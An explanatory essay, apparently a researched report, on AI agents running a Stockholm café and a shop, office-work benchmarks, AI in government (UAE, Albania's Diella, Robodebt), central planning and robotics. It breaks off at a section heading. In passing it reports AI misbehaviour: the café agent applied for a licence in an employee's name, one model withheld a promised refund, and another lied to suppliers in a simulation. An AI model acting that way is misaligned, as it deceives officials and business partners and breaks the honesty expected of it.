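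By early May the café had sold about $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending was for setting up, so the following months were a fairer test. On 12 November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days Mona's AI costs are at least as high as the takings. If each customer spends 80 kronor, ten sales bring in 800 kronor, about a quarter of the roughly 3,100 kronor a day the café took in during its first two weeks.

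One of Mona's decisions probably contributed to the decline. During the summer it stopped ordering any fresh food because pastries were going to waste, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said office workers and families come in at lunchtime, ask for something to eat and leave. Andon has since moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI, but the display case was still empty in November.

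A standard rule for goods that spoil shows what is wrong with aiming for no waste. If unsold stock is worthless, a shop should order enough to meet the whole day's demand on this share of days:

share of days = (price − cost) / price

A bun that costs 15 kronor and sells for 45 earns a profit of 30, or two-thirds of its price, so the café should run out on only one day in three and expect to throw some buns away on most of the others. Ordering none makes sense only if the chance of selling even one is below one in three. The rule leaves out the coffee people would have bought with their buns, which is a reason to order more. Mona had cut a cost that appeared in its records, but customers who walked out left no record unless a barista reported them.

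### Tests of office work

Researchers can measure office work more directly than shopkeeping because they can give a model and a professional the same assignment and compare the results. Scores on the two best-known tests differ widely. The best model's pass rate on the Remote Labor Index is 41.3%. On GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, the company's GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten professionals in 83% of comparisons by March 2026.

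The GDPval test covers 44 occupations, including nursing and law. People with long experience in each occupation wrote tasks based on their work, and others in the same field compared answers from AI models and professionals without knowing which were which. When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional just under half the time.

The Remote Labor Index has harder assignments than GDPval. The typical job took a freelancer more than 11 hours, and many involve animation, architectural drawings or video. A model has to deliver every file in a state a client would accept, and many first-round entries failed because files were missing or wouldn't open. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce more easily. OpenAI also reports its own models' scores, but its interest in high scores can't explain most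 of the gap.

In both tests, someone has already noticed that a job needs doing, written the instructions and gathered the files. The model submits its work once and never has to deal with the consequences. Managers do much of the work that these tests leave out. Luna would probably do well on a task that asked for an attendance policy, since it wrote a usable one for the shop, but neither test would have detected its failure to apply that policy over the following months.

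### Would better models fix the problems?

Anthropic argued after the first vending experiment that better tools and models could fix many of Claudius's mistakes, and that AI middle managers were plausible in the near future. The second phase supports the first claim, at least for record-keeping. Ordinary stock-control software would have shown Mona how many gloves it had, and a calendar reminder might have led Luna back to its attendance policy. Failures like these are weak evidence of how well an AI could manage with proper records.

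Andon also replayed the dismissal with seven leading models. The most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, and the weaker ones hesitated more, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). That suggests judgment improves with general ability. But replaying one decision can't show whether a stronger model would have raised the matter unprompted months earlier.

In July, a worker told Luna that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, which was by then running on Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than the one it had started with, recorded the delay as "no issue", News Anyway reports. Poor memory can't easily explain this, because the worker had just told Luna when they expected to arrive. The excessive leniency that Anthropic saw in Claudius seems to have persisted through several generations of models.

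Developers can probably train that leniency away, though doing so may make models more ruthless. Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money, and he worries about giving such models the power to fire people. Opus 4.6's unpaid refund is an example of this ruthlessness. A business needs a manager that can refuse customers' unreasonable requests but still pays the refunds it promises. Profit alone is a poor measure of whether a model does both, since cheating can raise profit.

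Sceptics can also argue that management requires someone to be accountable. When Mona applied for an alcohol licence, it wrote to the authorities in an Andon employee's name, on the assumption that officials would give a human priority. A human manager who did this could lose their job or face prosecution. Mona has no job or money to lose, and neither would a more capable model, so the responsibility falls on Andon, which can only correct or replace the agent.

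However, an AI can do a manager's work without being accountable for it. Andon signs the leases and employs the staff on behalf of its agents, so they don't need a legal identity of their own, and any other company could do the same. But owners may limit how much authority they hand over because they are reluctant to accept liability for decisions they didn't make.

Poor memory and gullibility explain most of the vending shop's failures, and both improved with better tools and models. They explain less of the failures in San Francisco and Stockholm, where the agents also didn't notice that a policy wasn't working or that customers were leaving hungry. Andon could test how much of this is bad management by giving a human the same budget to run a similar shop, with customers who don't know which manager is the AI. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the losses whether Luna and Mona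 are worse than an inexperienced human, who might also have struggled to pay the rent.

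## AI in government and economic planning

How much authority an AI receives matters even more in government than in business. A shop that keeps losing money eventually closes, but a ministry can treat people unfairly for years, and the people it harms can't switch to a competitor.

Government officials draft rules, allocate money and contracts, and decide individual cases, such as whether a family qualifies for a benefit. Politicians, and in a democracy voters, choose the aims this work should serve. AI already helps officials with all three tasks, though people usually make the final decision. No government is known to have let an AI choose its aims.

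### Individual cases

Canada's immigration department has used machine learning since 2018 to sort some visitor visa applications. The system applies patterns from past decisions and can confirm that a straightforward applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse anyone. The system still affects applicants it doesn't clear, because they have to wait for an officer to review the whole case.

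The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has promised much more. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The strategy his Cabinet approved in November is more cautious. Its target is for 50% of operations to be "supported by" agents, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), and an office could meet that target while its staff still made every decision.

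By December the UAE government had deployed about 140 AI assistants, according to WAM's *UAE builds future through innovation, infrastructure development* (2026). Mira, an agent that will let the public use government services, is due in March 2027. The number of assistants doesn't show which decisions they are allowed to make without an official. Ministers also have a reason to exaggerate, because the government is assessing them partly on how quickly they adopt AI.

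### Drafting laws

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it from a short prompt. The law was valid because the councillors had voted for it. But an AI that writes the first draft can influence a law without any formal power, especially if nobody reads the draft closely.

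The UAE announced in 2025 that AI would help write and review its laws, and claimed this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster (The Decoder, *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules*). A government white paper in January 2026 set out a plan to put all the country's legislation and case law into one machine-readable system, which would look for gaps and conflicts, draft new provisions for people to review, and track what each law does once it is in force (Pinsent Masons, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*). Presight, an Emirati AI company, helped develop the white paper (UAE Legislation, *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper*, 2026) and could profit from the plan.

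Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the UAE Cabinet, said at the launch that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). In November she said the government was still developing its legislative system, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reported.

In June 2025 the government announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the UAE Cabinet from January 2026, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025). In September 2026 the Cabinet approved 32 AI advisors that assess the effects of proposals and make recommendations. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* adds that it also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions with the support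 of AI agents, "within a governed framework". That phrase does not specify whether a minister must approve each decision. Even advisory software could end up making the decisions if ministers accepted nearly everything it recommended, so it would help to know how often they reject its advice.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella, which had until then been a digital assistant on the government's online portal. Rama said that decisions on public tenders would pass from the ministries "into the hands of Diella", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Albania has long struggled with corrupt contracts and wants to join the European Union, so he had good reason to want tenders that bribes could not influence.

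Diella did not legally become a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and that the decree appointing the Cabinet omitted Diella and made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning". A month after the announcement, Diella was still greeting the portal's users and answering simple questions. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* places it in a series of similar stunts that began in 2017, when a YouTuber petitioned to put a Russian voice assistant on the presidential ballot.

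Rama said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026). By February 2026 anti-corruption prosecutors had put the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. The allegations don't show that anybody tampered with Diella, but using a program to prevent bribery offers little protection if the people who control it take bribes.

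More than a year after the announcement, AI in procurement was still mostly a plan. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said its use would begin that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, sets the target for autumn of the following year. Rama later presented a new procurement model in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer had to collect paperwork for every bid (Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*). He also promised a second assistant, Gjoni, to work on procurement. He said that, contrary to the original idea, losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,”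 “Gjoni” is created*.

Diella is in real use, but for service-desk work. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that it has handled more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents.

### Robodebt

Governments have given software real power over people before, without calling it a minister. Australia did so in the Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. Australian benefits depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only what an employer had paid over the whole year. The welfare department's computers compared those records with what claimants had reported. If the two disagreed and the claimant didn't supply payslips or bank records, the system assumed that

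fortnightly income = yearly income / 26

This is right only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people on benefits don't. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, in which she correctly reports no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, so the formula assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. If her benefit should fall by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 a fortnight and bills her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

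Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, often by asking the employer. Under the new scheme, claimants had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. This saved the department enough work to increase its reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

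Lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal to the Cabinet left out their advice. Frontline staff complained to their managers. From 2017, members of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions ruled that averaged debts were invalid. Instead of appealing, which would have risked a published ruling from a higher level, the department kept sending the same demands to everyone else. Officials had promised savings of more than A$1 billion, so admitting the mistake would have caused a budget shortfall.

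Most claimants couldn't afford to sue. When a legal aid organisation took one claimant's case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department cancelled that debt. A second case progressed further, and the government's chief legal adviser concluded that the debts were unlawful. That November, the government stopped relying on averages alone. The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

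Robodebt used simple division rather than modern AI. A language model that could read payslips and ask about gaps in employment might have avoided many of the errors. However, the people in charge ignored correct legal advice, so a better system would not necessarily have prevented the failure. Modern AI could also repeat a mistake across hundreds of thousands of cases before a court heard one of them. Its mistakes might be harder to challenge too, because anyone with a calculator could show what was wrong with Robodebt's formula, but even specialists struggle to find an error among a model's billions of parameters. If AI agents had replaced the frontline staff, there would also have been fewer employees to complain about the scheme.

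### Could one office run an economy?

Robodebt lacked one fairly simple set of facts, the fortnightly earnings that claimants and employers knew. An office that ran a whole economy would need vastly more information. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether any central system could run one, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate over economic planning in 1920. He argued that if the state owned all the steel mills, machines and land, nobody would bid for them, so they would have no meaningful prices and planners couldn't tell which way of building something wasted more. For example, a planner might be able to build a bridge with either 500 tonnes of steel, or 4,000 tonnes of concrete and 50 more workers. Engineers can confirm that both bridges would stand, but nobody can add tonnes of steel to years of labour.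 In a market, the price of steel reflects what other buyers would give for it, so the planner can compare total costs.

Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices. Consumers would still choose what to buy, and workers would choose where to work. The board would tell factory managers to treat its prices as given, use the cheapest method, and produce up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it sold for. It would then watch stocks and adjust prices. If factories ordered 120,000 tonnes of steel and the mills offered 100,000, the board would raise the price of steel, and if steel piled up, the board would lower it. Lange pointed out that markets also find prices by trial and error.

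Friedrich Hayek, a student and colleague of Mises, thought Lange had assumed away the main difficulty. In a 1945 essay he argued that most economically useful knowledge never exists in one place. A shipper knows about a half-empty boat, and a foreman knows which machine will probably fail next week. They act on this knowledge when they have a reason to, but couldn't write all of it down for a planning board. Prices let them coordinate without writing it down. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users worldwide save tin without knowing why the price rose. Lange's board would have to set prices for millions of goods, many made to order for a single customer, and its prices would always be out of date.

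### The size of the sums

Hayek had also made a simpler objection in 1935, that nobody could solve so many equations. Lange was partly right when he answered, shortly before his death in 1965, that a computer could do it in less than a second.

A planner could start from an input-output table, a statistical table that records what each industry buys from every other industry. For each good, the total output has to cover what other producers use up and what final users want:

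x = Ax + d

Here x is the list of total outputs, d is the list of final demands, and A lists how much of each good it takes to make one unit of every other. Solving n such equations by the standard method takes about ⅔n³ steps, so doubling the number of goods multiplies the work by eight. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 0.7 seconds for a million goods and 21 years for a billion. A billion goods is plausible, because bread in Leeds on Monday is a different good from bread in Paris on Friday. Solving for a million products in 1,000 places on each of 365 days would take about a billion years.

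But most of the table is empty, because making any one good requires few of the others. A program can skip the empty entries and improve a rough answer through repeated passes. If each good uses only about 100 others, a hundred passes through even the largest of these tables would take about 10¹⁶ arithmetic steps. The arithmetic would take less than a second, though moving the data around would take much longer.

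The calculation becomes much harder when the planner must also choose between recipes and decide what to build. Half a chip factory is useless, so each large project is a yes-or-no decision, and 300 such decisions can be combined in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, too many for any computer to check. But planners can settle for a good plan instead of the best one, which markets don't find either. More computing power has therefore removed much of the objection about calculation, if the planner has the right numbers to put into A and d.

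Large companies are evidence for this, and they are the main subject of *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019) by Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski. Walmart and Amazon plan the movement of millions of products without an internal market. But they buy nearly everything at prices set by outside markets, so they show that large-scale planning is possible for a firm surrounded by markets, not that it would work without them, which is what Mises denied.

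### Chile's Cybersyn

Chile's socialist government tried to manage part of the economy by computer in the early 1970s. It had nationalised hundreds of firms but had too few experienced managers. In 1971 Fernando Flores, a young official at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design the system, which became known as Project Cybersyn.

Factories were to send a few figures each day by telex, a network of linked typewriters, to a mainframe computer in Santiago. The figures included output, stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers. Software compared them with past values and flagged any that looked unusual. The factory had a fixed time to deal with the problem before the warning went to the next level of management. Beer wanted most decisions to stay in the factories, so Cybersyn was never meant to solve a giant set of equations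 for the whole country.

Cybersyn proved most useful in October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike to bring down the government. Officials used the telex machines to find out which roads were open and where food and fuel were running short, and directed the lorries that were still running. The strike is good evidence that quick communication helps in an emergency, but much weaker evidence about automated planning, because people wrote the messages and made the decisions. The software was still incomplete, its data often arrived late, and the famous futuristic control room never got beyond a prototype.

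By May 1973 Project Cybersyn had connected about a quarter of Chile's nationalised firms to some degree. The military coup that September ended it. The trial was short, and Chile had shortages and very high inflation at the time, so nobody can tell from it how well a finished system would have worked.

### What more computing power doesn't supply

A modern Cybersyn could receive data from every machine each second, but its planners would still have trouble finding out what people want. Shop records show what customers bought from the shops available to them at current prices, but not what they would have given up for something nobody offered. Mona's café had this problem on a small scale, because its accounts did not show that some customers wanted lunch. AI could ask people what they want, and it might predict their answers quite well. But people can say they want a bigger flat without giving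 up anything else, as they would have to if they were paying for it. A planner who lets people spend a limited budget gets better information, and also brings back a market for consumer goods, as Lange intended.

People may also have reasons to lie to the planner. Soviet planners usually set each year's target for a factory by adding a few per cent to the previous year's output. A manager who could make 130 tractors and whose target was 100 had good reason to make 103, collect the bonus and hide the spare capacity, because making 130 would have raised the target permanently. With more computing power, planners could calculate a more exact plan, but they would still base it on the manager's false figures.

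Sensors can help, since an electricity meter makes idle machines hard to hide. Economists have also designed rules that reward honesty. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Such rules can fail when bidders collude, and when extended to many linked decisions, they can cost more money than they raise. If AI agents ran the factories, the planner might be able to inspect them more closely than human managers, but their reports still wouldn't be guaranteed to be honest. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers to increase its simulated bank balance.

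Disagreement about aims is a different sort of problem, because no missing fact would settle it. A planning program needs to know how much a hospital bed is worth compared with a school place. Suppose that a town has three equal groups of voters:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hospital | School | Road |
| B | School | Road | Hospital |
| C | Road | Hospital | School |

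A town that can build only one of a hospital, a school or a road may find that two of its three equal-sized groups prefer the hospital to the school, two prefer the school to the road, and two prefer the road to the hospital. Whatever the town builds, a majority would have preferred something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this puzzle in the 18th century, and faster computers can't solve it because no consistent majority ranking exists. An AI could suggest compromises or show each group what the others would lose under its choice, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each group's wishes get.

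### Competence and authority

Even if an AI made these decisions better than any minister, it wouldn't follow that people had to obey it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat, but can't order you to eat it. On this view, authority has to come from a procedure that the people bound by it could accept, such as regular elections in which they can vote.

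The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favorable to AI. He held that an authority is legitimate if people do better, by their own reasons, when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgment. An AI that allocated hospital beds so well that patients of every kind lived longer would have a fair claim to authority by this standard. This test is much harder to apply when people's reasons conflict, as they do over the hospital, the school and the road.

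Defenders of AI in government can also point out that people already obey experts they never elected, such as judges who send people to prison and central bankers who can make mortgages more expensive. In many countries, pensions rise by a formula each year without anyone voting on the amount. In a 2021 survey of 11 countries by IE University in Spain, 51% of European respondents even favoured replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. The question was hypothetical, however, and some respondents may just have been expressing dissatisfaction with their politicians.

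These precedents support giving AI narrow jobs under aims that elected politicians have set. The Bank of England chooses interest rates, for example, but the government sets its inflation target and Parliament can change its powers. Judges have to give reasons, which a higher court can reject. An AI can write reasons too, but they may not describe how it reached its decision. Human judges also sometimes rationalise, so this objection would weaken if researchers could reliably check a model's explanations.

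Accountability is harder for an AI to imitate. According to El País, Albania's opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Diella's reply to its critics, that it had no relatives or friends to favour, addressed nepotism but not who would be held responsible. Rama's decree dealt with that question better by making him responsible for the system, so Albanians can at least vote against him.

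That kind of control works only while people can still take over the AI's work. A parliament can vote to switch off an AI that runs the benefits office, but if the office has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a claim, payments would stop. Voters would also have less influence over a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. A government that wants to keep its authority over the system therefore has to keep paying some people to do work that the AI could do more cheaply.

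## Whether machines could do all the work, and when

People still do part of the work in every shop, factory and ministry described so far. The boldest forecasts assume full automation, in which machines do all of it. AI is improving much faster at office work than at manual work, so that assumption depends largely on whether skill at office work will carry over to manual work.

### From office work to robots

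Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. (An industrial explosion is fast, compounding growth of physical production once robots and factories can build more robots and factories.) To do every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, an AI would have to reason about space, predict how objects move, control things in real time and learn as it went. Binder thinks the same skills would let it run most machines. His longer essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, compares such an AI to a person operating an unfamiliar machine, who is passable within hours and proficient within months.

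Binder thinks suitable machines have existed for decades and lacked only a cheap, competent operator. Technicians have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and people also use remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Even crude hands can do a lot when well controlled. People who have lost an arm can farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers worked by a cable.

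This is good evidence that a skilled operator can make up for a poor hand, but weaker evidence that an AI trained on remote work would be a skilled operator. Someone who masters a crane in a few months has already spent decades handling objects. Human operators also got some feedback through touch. The wearer of a split hook feels the pull of the cable, and the early manipulators had mechanical linkages that passed some of the resistance back to the operator's hands. A robot needs sensors and software to get that information. Binder expects fleets of robot arms and simulators to supply the missing practice, since most grasps take only a second or two and a machine can repeat them endlessly.

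Binder also estimates how much of the work is physical, using a database of American occupations. He counts only the jobs that an economy would need if it did nothing but expand its own industry, which excludes waiters, teachers and doctors. More than half the work in these jobs needs no body, either because it is paperwork and coordination or because a machine economy could drop it. Another 6% is operating vehicles and cranes, and 8% is reading instruments or inspecting things. The other 33% requires movement and dexterity. Half of this manual work happens in factories and about a third outdoors. The rest is maintenance and repair, which is especially hard to automate because every breakdown is different and many happen in cramped places.

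A third of the work is still a lot. Binder says a rigorous answer for construction would grade every task from already demonstrated to truly hard, and that he hasn't done this. He guesses that a few per cent of tasks would be beyond today's machines even with an AGI in control, mainly routing floppy cables and working by feel where the robot can't see.

### What hands can feel

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built humanoids since the 1990s, is much less hopeful. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to step into people's manual jobs within decades. The most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks none has been strong and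 durable enough for real industrial work. (His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investors' money.)

Brooks thinks touch is the main thing missing. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a Swedish laboratory's video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles with the box, fails to pick up a fallen match, and takes about four times as long.

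Binder uses the same kind of experiment to argue the opposite, since people with numb fingertips are clumsy but still manage to pick things up. His argument is reasonable if only speed matters, because a robot that took four times as long as a person but worked all 168 hours of the week would light about as many matches as someone who worked 40 hours. But the woman could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. Few robots can sense anything like as much, so the experiment probably understates their handicap.

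Touch matters for training too. AI learned speech, images and language from recordings, photographs and text that people had already made, and these preserve what a listener, viewer or reader needs. Brooks points out that nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. When he wrote, Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids on video of people at work, but video doesn't show how hard someone is gripping. Other developers have a person steer a robot through a short task hundreds of times and then train a model to imitate the movements. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, estimates that such robots are accurate to within 1–3 centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to plug in a cable.

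One of Brooks's readers objected that sceptics had made a similar argument about language, saying no machine could master it without experience of the things that words refer to. Those sceptics were wrong. But the reader also admitted that language models had the whole internet to learn from, and that robots have no source of data that large.

Brooks and Binder disagree less than their titles suggest. Brooks disputes the claim that humanoids can take over existing jobs with no changes to the workplace, whereas Binder would make such changes. He would bolt tools directly to the robot's arm, add pins to parts so that they align themselves, and have whole broken modules replaced so that the robot needn't repair them in tight spaces. Even Timothy B. Lee, who expects robots to take decades, says in his conversation with Cotra that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if the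 world's machines had bigger knobs.

Redesign works best for new factories. It does little for existing mines, power lines and chip plants, which engineers laid out for human hands and which an AI would depend on while it built replacements. Full automation would remove one of Brooks's other objections. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot because its powerful motors can injure someone if it falls. In a factory with nobody inside, a fall would damage only equipment.

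### Demonstrations and success rates

Robot developers publish many videos of their robots but rarely publish success rates. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of a model from the company Physical Intelligence, using tasks they chose in their own laboratory. Without extra training, the model succeeded at simple tasks about 20–50% of the time. A general-purpose robot was then far from the 99% that Figure wanted on BMW's welding line. Few outsiders have tested newer models in this way, so these results are a poor guide to what robots can do in late 2026.

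Robots do much better on tasks that their developers have prepared for. In 2025 Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of fifteen household tasks, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Binder reports that Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but that a harder set has not yet been done. This rapid progress with simple grippers counts against the idea that robots need humanlike hands for such work. But the company knew the tasks in advance and could train for them, while a repair robot would have to handle faults nobody had listed.

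Marcus predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. That summer, Brooks complained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people in them.

Binder's answer is reasonable for factories, where a process that works 99.9% of the time is good enough if the AI notices and handles the exceptions. Production lines would then need many fewer people to mind them than they do today. But this wouldn't stop parts from wearing out, which Lee thinks is at least as serious a problem as clumsy hands. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week costs too much to keep, even if its software is very good.

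Ajeya Cotra suspects that inadequate AI limits robots more than inadequate hardware does. If she is right, progress could be sudden, because one better model could improve every robot already built. If hardware is the main limit, progress would require manufacturing new hands and motors.

### When people do only the last task

Holden Karnofsky, who expects AI to transform the economy, concedes in *Weak point in most important century* (Cold Takes) that automating "almost everything" could be very different from automating everything, because a few tasks that still need humans might slow down all the others. The size of that slowdown can be partly calculated.

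Suppose an economy has 100 workers, five on each of 20 equally important tasks. Machines then become able to do 19 of the tasks for free, in unlimited amounts, and all 100 workers move to the last task, which previously had five. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, total output is proportional to the output of the scarcest task, so it rises 20-fold.

In practice, people can often use a bit more of one thing to save on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when tasks must come in fixed proportions and gets larger as swapping gets easier. If there are n tasks, people still do m of them, and all the workers move to those m, then for any σ below 1

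rise in output = (n / m)^(1 / (1 − σ))

With 20 tasks, this gives:

| Tasks people still do | Rise in output if σ = 0 | Rise in output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 5 | 4-fold | 16-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 1 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

At σ = 0.5, one factor of 20 comes from the extra workers on the last task. The other comes from having unlimited amounts of everything else, so each unit of the last task adds more to total output.

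The economists Jones and Tonetti draw a more cautious lesson from the same kind of model. They set σ below 1, so that every task is essential and even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". The table fits their argument, since automating half the tasks raises output only two- to four-fold, and most of the gain comes when the last few are automated. Binder emphasises that a finite limit can still be very high, and adds that by the time production had grown 20-fold, somebody would probably have automated the remaining tasks too. The arithmetic supports his first point, but the second is a guess about engineering, and the tasks left until last would be the hardest to automate.

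The example also assumes that workers can move to the last task effortlessly. If nobody moved, output at σ = 0 would not rise at all, because the same five people would still be doing the scarce task (at σ = 0.5 it would rise 20-fold). A bookkeeper can't become an electrician in a week. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts a stage of AI-directed human labour before fully autonomous factories, which could partly solve this problem. An AI that guided the bookkeeper through an earpiece might greatly shorten the training, though nobody has shown this for skilled trades on a large scale.

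Some tasks must be done in a particular place or by someone the law authorizes. Spare office workers in London can't help at Lee's mine in Chile unless they go there. If a safety rule requires a licensed engineer to sign off each new plant, the number of licensed engineers limits the number of plants, and an AI can't change that by giving better instructions.

The result also depends heavily on how much of the work stays human. If Binder were wrong about robots and people had to keep doing all the manual work, which he puts at 33% of all work, output would rise only about three-fold at σ = 0, or nine-fold at σ = 0.5. Even a three-fold rise would be an enormous change, but output would then stop growing until robots improved or there were more people.

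### Low forecasts and slow adoption

Many economists expect far less than any of this. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He took one estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and another that using it would be profitable within ten years for just under a quarter of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. From experiments with early AI tools, he assumed that costs on these tasks would fall by about 15%. The gain is 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7% over the decade, and new investment raises the effect on total output to around 1%.

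Binder objects that this essentially freezes AI at its 2023 level for ten years. That is a fair criticism of the inputs, because models have improved too fast for a fixed list of tasks to stay accurate, as the past year's scores on the Remote Labor Index show. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, so better inputs wouldn't make it suitable for an economy in which machines do everything, but Acemoglu never set out to describe such an economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* rightly treats the disagreement as more about technology than economics, because a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen.

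Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even very capable AI would spread quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect organisations to take decades to change how they work, even after AI methods have been invented and built into products. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the late 19th century but gained little from them until the 1920s, when many had rebuilt their plants to use a small motor on each machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would include power stations and chemical plants.

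In reply, Binder points out that people have adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. He expects AGI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like a new machine, because a capable worker adapts to the firm. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* says that AI is spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared yet. Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that the AI industry in particular would adopt new systems within a couple of years, because it is lightly regulated and already automates whatever it can.

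Most of this evidence comes from software, which a customer can start using in minutes. Robots have spread much more slowly, even when they worked. Six years ago, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's pavement delivery robots and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but such robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, human help and low profits held them back. Self-driving taxis are further along. According to Brooks, Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, though in May it pulled back from motorways after several safety incidents. It also relies on staff who send instructions to cars that can't determine how to proceed, and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

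Binder's last defence is that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is true if the question is whether full automation will ever come, but a forecast of whether it will come by 2036 has to include those years.

### The dates people give

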